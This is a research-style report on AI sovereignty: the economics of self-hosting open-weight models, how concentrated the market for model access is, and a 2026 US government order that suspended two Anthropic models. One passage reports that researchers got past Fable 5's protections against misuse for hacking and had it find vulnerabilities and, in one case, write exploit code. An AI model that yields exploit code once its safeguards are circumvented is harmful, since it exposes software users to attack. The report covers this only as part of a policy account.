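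Switching suppliers would leave most countries dependent on the United States, because the strongest rivals to these five companies are also American. Meinhardt and colleagues also looked at smaller firms around the world that use the language of sovereignty, such as the French cloud company OVHcloud and the chip designer SiPearl, and found that most of the products they reviewed still rely on foreign technology at some level. They advise governments to seek more choice among suppliers, for example through open-source AI, while keeping access to the best systems. Many buyers may accept relying on foreign technology. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that adopting AI quickly can matter more than sovereignty for countries behind the technological frontier.

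### The comparison with oil

Vili Lehdonvirta has compared countries that control compute with oil producers, whose control of a critical resource gave them outsized influence in world affairs. Yew, Creasey and colleagues (2026) draw a less hopeful lesson from the history of oil in *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty*. They look mainly at the decades before Middle Eastern states nationalised their oil, when American and British companies ran the industry under long contracts called concessions.

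Some of their parallels concern language. Standard Oil of California's Saudi venture, which became the Arabian American Oil Company (Aramco), described its work as a partnership that would modernise the country. Nvidia uses similar words about sovereign AI. The resemblance proves little, because companies that do share power with their customers also call them partners.

In Iran, the Anglo-Persian Oil Company, now BP, repeatedly clashed with the government and workers over profits and labour. It responded with formulas for calculating royalties, which gave both sides something to negotiate and kept the question of who should control the oil out of the negotiations. In the 1970s, new contracts replaced the concessions and formally gave producing countries more ownership and control. But governments that could not see how a company operated, or could not judge what they saw, could hardly exercise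 "more than token authority over the oil companies".

That last finding also applies well to AI. A ministry may own a data centre outright and still be unable to inspect the closed model running in it or find out why its answers have changed.

The comparison is weaker on bargaining power. Yew and colleagues acknowledge that oil companies came to the host countries to buy a resource, whereas AI companies come to sell one. Oil is also tied to particular places, while data centres can go almost anywhere with enough electricity. By 1973 the producing states had won rights over their oil and were coordinating output, and Western governments felt threatened. A state that seized a foreign data centre would gain a much less durable asset. The chips would soon be old, since Nvidia brought out new flagship chips in 2017, 2020 and 2023, and the developer of any closed model on the machines could withdraw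 it.

Yew and colleagues recommend measuring how much technology and skill a country acquires from such deals. Nvidia has trained more than 100,000 AI developers in India. This training could help India run and scrutinise AI systems itself, although people who learn on Nvidia's tools may find it harder to switch to others.

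## What does it take to run a strong model on one's own machines?

An organisation with its own chips and an open-weight model still has to run the model at a tolerable cost. In the invented example of the $100 job, the buyer could do the job on its own machines for $10, slightly less than competing hosts charged. That can be realistic for a small model, but a host can usually run a large one much more cheaply because it shares each machine among many more users.

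### Why many users are cheaper than one

To write a single token, a chip has to read the model's weights from its memory and then do arithmetic with them. Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, starts with the simplest case, a model that fits on one chip. Each step takes as long as the slower of two operations:

- reading, which takes the size of the weights divided by the speed of the memory;
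- arithmetic, which takes the number of users times the calculations per token, divided by the speed of the processor.

Once the chip has read the weights, it can use them to write the next token for hundreds of people at once, so only the arithmetic grows with the number of users. Engineers call a group of requests processed together a batch.

Take Llama 3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta with 70 billion weights. At one byte each, they take up 70 gigabytes (GB) and just fit on an H100, which has 80 GB of memory and reads about 3,300 GB per second. One reading therefore takes 21 milliseconds, so a lone user gets about 47 tokens per second. The arithmetic for one token takes less than a tenth of a millisecond, and the processor spends the rest of the time waiting. In the same 21 milliseconds it could serve about 300 users. Erdil assumes that an H100 rents for $2 an hour, which gives these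 ideal costs:

| Users in the batch | Tokens per second, all users together | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47 | $11.80 |
| 10 | 470 | $1.18 |
| 100 | 4,700 | $0.12 |
| 300 | 14,100 | $0.04 |

Beyond about 300 users the arithmetic takes longer than the reading, so everyone's text slows down and the cost stops falling.

Real machines do worse than this. The chip also has to store intermediate data for each user's text, and the weights leave only 10 GB for it. Operators therefore spread a model over several chips, which frees memory and lets the chips share the work of reading the weights. But the chips then have to exchange partial results many times for every token, which takes time. When Erdil adds these delays to his model, he estimates that seven H100s can serve Llama 3 70B to 136 users at once, giving each user 107 tokens per second at $0.27 per million tokens.

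An operator can give each user faster text by using smaller batches, but the cost per token rises steeply. In Erdil's economical setup for DeepSeek-V3, a large open-weight model from China, 54 H100s serve 247 users at 116 tokens per second each, for $1.10 per million tokens. The highest speed in his analysis is 215 tokens per second, with 14 chips serving a single user. At $2 per chip-hour, that comes to about $36 per million tokens, more than thirty times the cost for less than twice the speed. Adding more chips would slow the text down, because the chips would spend more extra time exchanging data than they saved by reading the model's weights faster.

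The newest large models need even bigger batches. Most of them divide the bulk of their weights into blocks called experts and use only a few for each token. *Kimi K3*, Moonshot AI's description of an open-weight model that the Chinese company released in July 2026, lists 896 experts, of which 16 work on any one token. A machine serving one user therefore reads 1.8% of the experts at each step. But different users' tokens need different experts. If the choice of experts is random, Erdil's formula implies that a batch of 56 users needs about 64% of them. Each user's share of the reading is then 1.1%, not much better than the 1.8% for a lone user. With 500 users the share falls to 0.2%. A small organisation therefore gets little of the saving that batching brings to a large host.

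Small operators are at less of a disadvantage with long documents. Large operators can spread the cost of reading a model's weights across many users, but the data the model stores about each user's text (the KV cache) has to be read separately. Erdil calculates that with a text of 100,000 tokens, Mistral Large 2 has to read 36 GB of this data for each token it generates. That costs at least $6 per million tokens, however many users there are. DeepSeek-V3 compresses the cache, which cuts this cost to about a sixth.

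### What an empty machine costs

A batch can only be as large as demand allows. Patil (2026), in *Beyond Per-Token Pricing*, measured how much this matters by sending between 1 and 200 requests per second to H100s rented at $6.98 an hour. Each request had 512 tokens to read and 256 to write. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, on one chip:

| Requests per second | Cost per million tokens written | Typical wait for the first token |
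|---|---|---|
| 1 | $7.60 | 0.04 seconds |
| 10 | $0.79 | 0.05 seconds |
| 25 | $0.37 | 0.11 seconds |
| 50 | $0.32 | 0.42 seconds |
| 200 | $0.31 | 3.7 seconds |

Sustaining one request per second through an eight-hour day would take 1,440 employees sending 20 requests each. If the machine then sat idle for the other 16 hours, the cost would triple to about $23 per million tokens.

Patil found the same pattern with three models, each at two levels of numerical precision. A token cost 17.5 to 36.3 times as much at one request per second as at full load. His tests leave out some common ways of saving computation, so real services may do better. However, a service cannot run at full load if people are waiting for its replies. When Patil required 99% of requests to start within 0.3 seconds and continue at a steady pace, tokens cost 13% to 91% more than the minimum.

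A host with thousands of customers can also keep its machines busier. Its customers work at different hours and in different time zones, so one customer's requests can fill the gaps that another leaves. An organisation that buys enough machines for its own busiest hour has to pay for them even when they sit idle.

### Kimi K2 on sixteen chips

In *A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment*, Pan, Chodnekar and colleagues (2025) calculated how long it would take buyers to recover the price of their hardware by no longer paying for closed models. The largest of the nine open-weight models they considered was Kimi K2, an earlier Moonshot model with a trillion weights. At one byte each, the weights need about 1,000 GB of memory. They allow for 16 A100 chips with 80 GB each, which cost $240,000 at $15,000 apiece.

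They put the output of these chips at 800 tokens per second and 506.9 million tokens per month, which implies about 176 hours of use a month, or 22 eight-hour working days. Over 36 months the machine would produce 18.2 billion tokens, so the chips alone would cost about $13 per million tokens. Electricity adds about 33 cents per million. If the machine had enough work to run day and night, the chips would cost about $3.20 per million.

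Pan and colleagues compare this with the prices of closed models. The purchase would pay for itself in 8.7 months against Claude 4 Opus, which was very expensive, but would take 69.3 months against GPT-5. After almost six years, the chips would be several generations old. The calculation leaves out staff costs and assumes the machine is fully used throughout working hours. It also counts two thirds of the tokens as output, which costs more than input. For the insurance clerk's summary, with 2,000 tokens read and 400 written, GPT-5 would cost $2.71 per million tokens, not the $7.08 implied by the assumed mix. The buyer's own machine would also process this input-heavy mix faster, since it can read many tokens at once.

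People can also rent Kimi K2 from a host such as Novita AI, which offered Kimi K2.6, a 2026 successor of the same size, at $0.95 per million tokens read and $4.00 per million written. With Pan and colleagues' mix of input and output, that averages about $3 per million tokens. An owner pays about $13.50 per million for chips and electricity if the machine runs only during working hours, and still about $3.50 if it never stops. Novita AI's price also has to cover its staff, buildings and any profit.

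However, the assumed 800 tokens per second is probably too low. It amounts to 50 per chip, whereas Erdil predicts about 530 per chip for a well-tuned system running DeepSeek-V3, a model of similar design. Part of this roughly tenfold difference comes from better hardware, since Erdil finds that an H100 does the work of roughly two A100s. Part comes from speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them together, which can double the speed. Together, these explain a factor of four or five, and larger batches could account for much of the rest. A first-time owner might not reach the speed Erdil predicts.

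The owner can match a host's costs only with demand similar to a host's. Suppose the 16 chips could produce 3,200 tokens per second. They would then cost $3.30 per million tokens if run only during working hours, or 80 cents if run around the clock, both well below the host's price. But to use that capacity during working hours, the owner would need enough work for two billion tokens every month. At 30 tokens per second per person, more than 100 people would have to be receiving text at every moment of the working day.

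### Why other studies reach different answers

Olympio, Servera Bondroit and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducible LLM Inference Benchmarking*, criticise Pan and colleagues for relying on theoretical speeds. They tested three models of 7 to 8 billion weights on a rented A100 that costs about $2,240 a month. To match the price of a commercial service that charges $0.60 per million tokens, the A100 would have to produce 3.7 billion tokens a month, or 14.9 billion if the service charges $0.15. They put its actual output, at 70% use, at about 288 million tokens a month, so renting the chip looks much more expensive than using the service at either price.

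The monthly output of 288 million tokens is hard to reconcile with the paper's own measurements. It equals about 157 tokens per second, roughly what two or three users together received when the machine was quiet. With 200 users connected, each received between 21 and 27 tokens per second. If all 200 were receiving text at once, the chip would produce between 7.6 and 9.8 billion tokens a month at 70% use. This is an upper estimate, since some users will have been waiting for the machine to read their prompts. The gap suggests that the 288 million figure leaves out batching, and that a busy A100 could beat a price of $0.60 but not $0.15.

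Knoop and Holtmann (2026) reach a much more favourable conclusion in *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs*. They tested models of 8 to 27 billion weights on consumer graphics cards and estimate the full cost, including the card, at $0.02 to $0.09 per million tokens. At 30 million tokens a day, a $2,000 card pays for itself in 59 days compared with paying for GPT-5 mini, and in 292 days compared with the cheaper GPT-5 nano. At one million tokens a day, the comparison with GPT-5 nano gives a payback time of 24 years.

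| Study | Model and hardware | Use assumed | Compared with | Result for the owner or renter of chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | Kimi K2 on 16 purchased A100s | Full load in working hours | Leading closed models | Pays off in 9 to 69 months |
| Patil | Models of 8 to 47 billion weights on one or two rented H100s | 1 to 200 requests per second | Closed models at $12 or more per million tokens written | Cheaper, except at very low traffic |
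| Olympio and colleagues | Models of 7 to 8 billion weights on one rented A100 | 288 million tokens a month | Services at $0.15 to $0.60 | Much more expensive |
| Knoop and Holtmann | A model of 8 billion weights on one purchased consumer card | 30 million tokens a day | GPT-5 nano and GPT-5 mini | Pays off in 59 to 292 days |

Much of the disagreement is about what the hardware costs. At Patil's price, renting an H100 for 12 days costs as much as buying Knoop and Holtmann's consumer card. A machine that cheap can pay off even if it is idle most of the time. On short prompts, the card produced 4,678 tokens per second for 64 simultaneous users, or about 400 million tokens a day, so 30 million a day would use only about 7% of its capacity. Kimi K2 can't be run this cheaply, because its weights alone would fill more than thirty of these cards, and storing users' text would take additional memory.

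The studies also compare small models with very different alternatives. Patil compares small open-weight models with leading closed models, which do better work. Knoop and Holtmann similarly calculate that their card pays for itself in four days against Claude Opus 4.5, though they say Opus is in a different class. A buyer who is satisfied with a small model should compare the card with the cheapest host of a small model. In 2026 at least one host served Llama 3.1 8B for about $0.025 per million tokens. At 30 million tokens a day, that host would charge 75 cents daily, and the $2,000 card would take more than seven years to pay for itself.

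So the cost studies support buying hardware when the alternative is a closed model priced far above the cost of running a good enough open-weight one. They support it much less when a competing host will run the same open-weight model.

### The same model from different hosts

Comparing hosts by price assumes that they all deliver the same thing. He, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption in *You Cannot Pick a Provider from the Price List*, which is also the source of the $0.025 price. They sent questions in mathematics, general knowledge, programming and other subjects to competing hosts of six open-weight models, and repeated the tests 13 and 43 days later.

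For the same model and task, the most expensive host charged up to 8.8 times as much as the cheapest, and the slowest took up to 68 times as long as the fastest. Every host scored 100% on simple classification, but Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy on mathematics ranged from 40% to 75% depending on the host. One host's version of that model did nearly as well as others on general knowledge but failed badly at multi-step reasoning, so a customer who had checked only the knowledge questions would have missed the problem.

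In all 21 larger comparisons, more expensive hosts tended to respond faster. Price had almost no relation to accuracy (median correlation 0.05) or to whether the host was available.

Hosts can differ because they compress the weights to save memory, use different software or cut answers short. He and colleagues could not tell which of these caused each difference, and hosts that advertised the same compression still differed sharply. They reached every host through one intermediary and from one location, and some of the tests were small, so the exact gaps are less certain than the overall pattern.

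Customers can deal with much of this by testing. When He and colleagues chose the cheapest host that was reliable and scored within five percentage points of the best, they typically saved about half of what the most expensive host charged. In a 36-hour trial with real requests, their automatic system moved from a host charging $1.04 per million tokens to one charging $0.21, and 88% of its answers were correct. Customers have to keep testing, though, since the best choice changed in 4 of 17 cases within the first 13 days, usually because a host had become unavailable or recovered.

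Owning the machine removes some of this uncertainty, because the owner decides which version of the model runs and how far to compress it, and so knows when it has changed. Compression is still tempting, though. Knoop and Holtmann found that storing weights in four bits made one model 58% faster on their best card but lowered its score on a test of general knowledge from 77.3% to 75.1%.

### How much use justifies the hardware?

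The strongest open-weight models need more hardware now than when Kimi K2 was released. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights. Moonshot trained it to work with most of them stored in four bits, so they take up roughly 1,500 GB instead of the 2,800 GB they would need at one byte each. The chip maker AMD lists a single machine with eight of its MI355X chips as sufficient to run the model. That machine can serve some users, but it can't serve many people cheaply. According to Northflank, a company that sells hosting for such models, Moonshot recommends 64 or more accelerator chips for a production service.

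In October 2026 Moonshot announced a stronger version, Kimi K3.1 Pro. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) describes it as K3 with further training, so it should need about as much memory as K3. The weights have been available to download since early November (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). People who would rather not run it themselves can pay Moonshot $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written (Willison, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026).

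These figures allow a rough estimate of when owning the chips costs less than paying Moonshot. Knoop and Holtmann put the price of an H100 at $25,000 or more, so 64 of them would cost at least $1.6 million, or $44,000 a month over three years. Moonshot charges an average of $4.67 per million tokens if two thirds of them are input, as in Patil's tests. At that price, the chips alone would pay for themselves at about 9.5 billion tokens a month. If the owner also hired two engineers at $200,000 a year each, the threshold would rise to nearly 17 billion. Servers, networking and electricity would raise it further.

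An office worker who sends 20 requests a day, each the size of Patil's, uses about 340,000 tokens a month, so it would take almost 50,000 such workers to reach 17 billion. AI agents can use far more because they can work for hours and reread long files at every step. A programmer whose agents went through 10 million tokens a day would use as many tokens as 650 office workers, and fewer than 80 such programmers would reach 17 billion a month. But much of what the agents read would be repeated text, and Moonshot and other sellers charge much less for that, so the real number of programmers needed would be higher.

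A large bank, a technology company or a national government could therefore own the hardware for one of the strongest open-weight models and pay no more than it would pay Moonshot. A university or a medium-sized firm probably could not. At Pan and colleagues' hardware prices, an owner running Kimi K2 would need about 2.5 billion tokens of work a month to match Novita AI's price. The machine could produce only 2.1 billion at 800 tokens per second, so the owner would also need to batch requests effectively. Almost any office could afford the one consumer card needed for a small model, though renting may still be cheaper.

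Cost matters less to an owner who mainly wants protection against being cut off. In the Kimi K2 case, an organisation with 507 million tokens of work a month would pay about $6,800 a month for its own chips and electricity, or about $1,500 to the host. Running its own machines would therefore cost about $64,000 more a year, plus staff. A hospital network or a ministry might find that a reasonable price for a model that no outside company can switch off, but an ordinary business might not.

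The minimum size of these machines also affects how a government should share out chips. If it gave one A100 to each of 16 universities, none of them could run Kimi K2, because each chip would hold less than a tenth of the weights. Putting the same 16 chips in one place would let all the universities use the model, and some could use the chips when others didn't need them.

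## How concentrated is the market for model use?

Few organisations have enough work to justify running one of the strongest models themselves, so most buy access from a company that runs one. If they could choose among hundreds of similar sellers, no seller could dictate terms. The objection to spreading hardware assumes that they can choose among only a few. The data support that assumption to different degrees depending on whether one counts tokens, money or requests.

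### The concentration index

Economists often measure how concentrated a market is with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of each company's percentage market share. Four companies with 25% each score 4 × 25² = 2,500. If one of the four has 70% and the others have 10% each, the score rises to 70² + 3 × 10² = 5,200. A monopoly scores 10,000. Dividing 10,000 by the score gives the number of equal-sized companies that would produce it.

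Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, calculated the index for companies that sell inference:

| Period | Index | Equal-sized companies with the same score |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | 4,558 | 2.2 |
| Early 2024 | 3,215 | 3.1 |
| Third quarter of 2024 | 2,650 | 3.8 |
| Early 2025 | 2,290 | 4.4 |
| Early 2026 | 2,086 | 4.8 |

Over these three years, OpenAI's share fell from 65% to 34%, and the combined share of the four largest companies fell from about 95% to 81%. The share of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, rose from zero to 13% within 18 months.

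Du calls the market since 2025 "moderately concentrated" and concludes that it is correcting itself, which makes antitrust action less urgent. But that label relies on an old threshold of 2,500 for high concentration. The merger guidelines that American regulators issued in 2023 set the threshold at 1,800, and Global Legal Post reports that the second Trump administration decided to keep them. By that standard, the market was highly concentrated throughout the period. Regulators use the threshold to identify mergers that may harm competition, so a high score does not prove that any company is abusing its position.

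The market shares used to calculate the index are also weak evidence. Du collected prices for 318 models and records of training costs, but had no data on how much customers bought. Du calls the shares "proxy-based" but does not describe the proxy. Other sources confirm that OpenAI has lost share, but they disagree about how concentrated the market is now.

### Tokens and money

Suppose customers buy 80 million tokens from closed models at $6 per million and 20 million from open-weight models at $1 per million. The closed models then have 80% of the tokens but 96% of the revenue ($480 of $500).

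Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, found almost exactly these proportions on OpenRouter, a gateway through which developers can reach hundreds of models with one account. Between May and September 2025, closed models accounted for an average of about 80% of its tokens and 96% of its revenue, and cost roughly six times as much as open-weight models. Nagle and Yue estimated revenue by multiplying tokens by the lowest listed prices. OpenRouter handled just under 1% of the market, and its users were probably more willing than most to try open-weight models.

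In one September week, the ten largest developers earned roughly $4.3 million through OpenRouter. Anthropic's models brought in $2.7 million of that, Google's $831,000, OpenAI's $359,000 and DeepSeek's $76,000. The concentration index for those revenues is about 4,400, more than twice Du's latest figure.

The 80% figure is now out of date. In a 2026 snapshot of OpenRouter by the investor Tom Tunguz, open-weight models had 69% of the tokens. Their share also rose on a gateway run by the American software company Vercel, from 11% of tokens in April 2026 to 36% in July, according to Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026). Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026) puts their share at 62% on August 22.

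Spending has shifted much less. Open-weight models took under 4% of spending on Vercel's gateway until June and 8.6% in July. Anthropic received 65% of July's spending with 30% of the tokens, because its average token cost 4.4 times as much as everyone else's. Vercel's July figures give a concentration index of roughly 1,800 to 2,000 by tokens and more than 4,400 by spending.

DeepSeek gained tokens mainly because its models were cheap, and its share of spending barely changed. The growth in open-weight spending came from two new models made for long tasks, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM 5.2. They cost more than eleven times as much per token as DeepSeek's models. This suggests that open-weight developers can earn substantial revenue when their models are good enough for work that customers used to give to closed models. Vercel values all usage at list prices, ignoring discounts, and counts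 only four open-weight developers, all Chinese.

Token counts and spending both matter for influence over AI. Token counts are a better guide to which models people use for everyday work. Spending shows where customers think the extra quality is worth paying for, and it finances the next generation of models.

### Requests and revenue

On Vercel's gateway, a request to Kimi K3 used about twelve times as many tokens as a request to its predecessor, so a model used for long tasks can have a small share of requests but a large share of tokens.

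*When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) finds that three models received 70% of requests to popular open-weight models. The index is 2,020 if each model is counted separately. But the top two were both DeepSeek models and together received 57% of requests, so an index by developer would be at least 3,280. Use of open-weight models can therefore be about as concentrated as use of closed ones.

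More companies can serve an open-weight model than a closed one. Nagle and Yue found 16 hosts offering DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model, on OpenRouter, while only OpenAI and Microsoft offered GPT-5. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) counted 27 companies selling inference on OpenRouter in early 2025 and 90 by the end of the year, most of them serving mainly open-weight models. A customer who has a dispute with one of DeepSeek's hosts can get the same model from another.

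Company revenues are also hard to compare. When a customer pays a cloud company $100 for Claude and the cloud company keeps part of it, Anthropic can report either the full $100 or only what it receives. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) warns that an estimate of $30 billion for Anthropic's annualised revenue in March 2026 partly uses the first method. It also estimates that consumers provide about 66% of OpenAI's revenue and 20% of Anthropic's. Data on API sales leave out ChatGPT subscriptions, so they understate OpenAI's reach among the general public.

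### What businesses report

The most widely quoted figures for business use come from the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures. *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* (Tully, Redfern and colleagues, 2025) estimates that Anthropic received 40% of business spending on model APIs, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%, for a total of 88%. The estimates draw on a survey that asked 495 decision-makers at American companies what share of their AI work ran on each model. Menlo weighted the answers by company size and checked them against published financial results.

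The same series does not show the market becoming less concentrated. In 2023 OpenAI had 50%, Anthropic 12% and Google 7%, or 69% together. OpenAI has since lost almost half its share, but Anthropic and Google together gained more than it lost. The index for 2025 is about 2,800, which is not clearly lower than in 2023. Chinese open-weight models had only about 1% of use in this survey, so Du's 13% for DeepSeek cannot apply to American businesses.

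Menlo Ventures has invested in Anthropic, which its survey ranks first. a16z, a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenAI, surveyed 100 of the world's largest companies and found that OpenAI received about 56% of their spending on models. EMARKETER's *OpenAI leads, Anthropic surges as enterprise AI shifts to multi-model reality* reports that those companies expected OpenAI to receive 53% in 2026, and Anthropic and Google 18% each. Each investor's survey gives the largest share to the company in which it holds a stake, though differences in who answered and what they counted may explain part of the gap. The three companies' combined share is nearly the same in both surveys, at 88% and 89%.

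*The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (Costa, 2026) cites both surveys and points out both investments. Costa may have a financial interest too. He argues that businesses need new systems to manage several AI providers at once, and he works at AIx4All and at HCLTech, an IT services company. Companies like HCLTech could earn money by building such systems.

Data from software suppliers give another ranking. Langfuse (2025), whose product monitors applications built on AI models, put OpenAI's share at 55% in September 2025, down from 83% a year earlier, and Anthropic's at 7%. The estimates of Anthropic's share in 2025 (7%, 40% and 62%) differ because they cover different customers and count different things.

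| Measure | Period | Largest company | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy-based shares (Du) | Early 2026 | OpenAI, 34% | 2,086 |
| Tokens on Vercel's gateway | July 2026 | Anthropic, 30% | 1,800 to 2,000 |
| Spending on Vercel's gateway | July 2026 | Anthropic, 65% | More than 4,400 |
| Revenue on OpenRouter (Nagle and Yue) | One week in September 2025 | Anthropic, 62% | About 4,400 |
| API spending by American businesses (Tully and colleagues) | Late 2025 | Anthropic, 40% | About 2,800 |
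| Large companies' expected model spending (a16z) | 2026 | OpenAI, 53% | About 3,500 |

The lowest of these figures is around the American threshold for a highly concentrated market, and the measures based on money are well above it.

### Can buyers leave?

A large seller has less power if its customers can easily go elsewhere. In July 2025 Menlo Ventures (2025) asked 150 technical decision-makers whether they had changed models or providers over the past year. Only 11% had switched to another provider, while 66% had moved to a newer model from the same provider and 23% had changed nothing. Menlo Ventures describes switching as relatively easy but increasingly rare.

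Many companies add a second or third provider without leaving the first. Costa cites the a16z survey, in which 81% of large companies were testing or using at least three model families in January 2026, up from 68% in mid-2025. JPMorgan designed its internal AI system, which serves over 200,000 employees, so that the bank could change models. Harvey, which sells AI tools to lawyers, began with OpenAI alone. It added models from Anthropic and Google after tests in which seven models beat its original system, each with different strengths.

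Demirer and colleagues studied customers of OpenRouter and of Microsoft's Azure cloud. The share of firms using more than one model rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to about 50% in mid-2025, but most of these multi-model firms still gave one model over 90% of their work. Two of the four economists work at Microsoft and one at Amazon, and both companies sell access to closed models. Azure did not yet offer Claude during the study, so the data could overstate a firm's reliance on OpenAI's models if it used them on Azure and bought Claude elsewhere.

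Even a rarely used second provider can strengthen a buyer's bargaining position. The buyer has already signed a contract with that provider and tested its model, which removes much of the switching cost that raised the price ceiling in the invented example of the $100 job.

Customers who use a gateway switch models far more readily. Among the thousands of teams that used more than 10 million tokens on Vercel's gateway in both June and July 2026, three in five changed at least a quarter of their mix of models. Vercel writes that switching takes one line of code, though it has an interest in saying so, and the rest of the switch is harder than changing that line. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, finds that switching becomes difficult for technical reasons and because of people's habits, and that price alone explains little of what people use.

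Many customers keep using closed models even though they could apparently save money by switching to open-weight ones. Nagle and Yue looked for cases in which customers used a closed model although an open-weight one was cheaper and scored higher on standard tests. They calculate that moving this work would cut average prices by more than 70% and would have saved customers about $24.8 billion market-wide in 2025. That total is extrapolated from OpenRouter's small share of the market and depends on the tests measuring what customers need. One respondent told Menlo Ventures that their company had started with Llama and DeepSeek, but that these could not keep up with closed models over time. Other customers may distrust Chinese developers or think that rewriting their software is not worth the trouble.

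The market leader has nevertheless changed often. Demirer and colleagues found that Anthropic, Google and Elon Musk's xAI each had the largest share of tokens on OpenRouter at some point in 2025. The market is growing so fast that a company that wins most of the new work can overtake one that keeps all its old customers. Menlo Ventures estimates that spending on model APIs rose from $3.5 billion to $8.4 billion in about six months.

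### Falling prices, except at the top

Competition has made AI of a given quality much cheaper. Demirer and colleagues estimate that the price of state-of-the-art 2023 performance had fallen about a thousandfold by late 2025, and that prices fell similarly at other performance levels. Open-weight models cost about 90% less than closed models of the same measured intelligence.

Yet the average price customers paid per token stayed roughly constant, because they kept moving to better models. Within a month of Anthropic releasing its Claude 4 models in 2025, 45% of Anthropic's users in the Menlo Ventures survey had adopted Claude 4 Sonnet, and the share using the older Sonnet 3.5 had dropped from 83% to 16%.

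Du divides models into three tiers and estimates how long it takes for prices in each to halve:

| Tier | Time for the price to halve | Price left after three years | Variation in prices that the trend explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | 1.10 years | 15% | 19% |
| Middle | 1.55 years | 26% | 31% |
| Flagship | 3.59 years | 56% | 3% |

It is safer to say that flagship prices showed no clear trend, because the fitted trend rests on only 12 prices and explains little of the variation in them. Du also sorted models partly by price, so a flagship model that became cheap could drop out of the tier, and the data for that tier would then miss its price cut.

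These declines are much slower than a thousandfold in two or three years because Du tracks the prices of whatever companies sell in each tier, and the models in every tier keep improving. Demirer and colleagues instead track the lowest price for a fixed level of quality.

High prices for a new ability can disappear quickly once a rival offers it. OpenAI charged $15 per million input tokens for o1, a model that works through problems at length before answering. In early 2025 DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model of the same kind, and charged $0.55. But a few months later OpenAI charged $10 for o3, its next such model. The developer of the best model can charge a high price until others catch up, then release a better one. Costa, citing an industry survey, reports that prices for the most capable models have risen again since 2025.

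An average price can also mislead, because it changes when customers switch models. The average price per token on Vercel's gateway rose by almost 20% in May 2026, stayed flat in June and fell by 13.6% in July. All of July's fall came from customers choosing cheaper models.

Cheap older quality helps the insurance clerk much more than it helps a bank that needs the best model available.

### What market shares leave out

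These figures exclude organisations that run open-weight models on their own machines, because nobody sells them tokens. Closed models' share of total use is therefore lower than reported, by an unknown amount. The missing users matter especially here because they are the hardware owners who depend least on any provider.

An overall market share can also hide a monopoly over a particular job. If only one model can find a certain class of software flaw, its developer controls all of that work, even if it sells only 5% of the world's tokens. But a company with half of all sales has little power over customers who could switch tomorrow to a cheaper model that does the same work.

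Model developers can exercise power without changing their market share. Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026) reports that when OpenAI changed how software connected to GPT-3.5, hundreds of applications faced costly migrations. The makers of those applications could have remained OpenAI customers throughout, leaving its share of sales unchanged.

The index also counts companies as independent rivals when they may not be. Amazon has invested $8 billion in Anthropic, and Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models, has agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are also all subject to American law. If they were counted as one company for that reason, the index for the survey by Tully and colleagues would rise from about 2,800 to at least 7,700.

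## How have companies and governments used control over access?

American law applies to all three leading developers of closed models. In June 2026 the US government used it to stop foreigners from using two closed models, and as a result everyone lost access to Claude Fable 5 for almost three weeks. Companies have also restricted access on their own, for security, because a customer had become a rival, or because they were short of chips.

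### The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on June 9. Anyone could use Fable 5, which had strong protections against misuse for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer protections, and Anthropic gave it only to selected partners who defend software against attacks.

Researchers at Amazon then found a way around some of Fable 5's protections. Anthropic later said they got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, reports that the finding reached the Trump administration through Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and rents chips to it, but its influence here came from talking to officials, not from its hardware.

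The two sides disagree about what happened next. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, says that officials asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that the company refused (quoted accounts are relayed in Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). Anthropic called the weakness narrow and wrote that other public models could find the same flaws without any special trick (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026).

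Anthropic received the order at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday, June 12, in a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary. The company had 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). Anthropic needed a licence to let any foreign person use either model anywhere in the world, and it faced criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprinted Bloomberg story that quotes the letter. Lutnick did not explain the security concern.

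The order did not forbid Americans to use the models, but they lost access too. Blocking access from other countries would not have been enough, because the order also covered foreigners in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone that night. Its older models stayed available.

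HSF Kramer notes that Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to let it collect customers' nationality. With that information, Anthropic could obey a similar order by cutting off only foreign nationals, which would give American customers much less reason to object.

Access came back in stages. On June 26 Lutnick wrote again to say that organisations on an attached list, and their foreign employees, no longer needed a licence for Mythos 5. The list covered more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). Lutnick kept the right to change it "at any time", as quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

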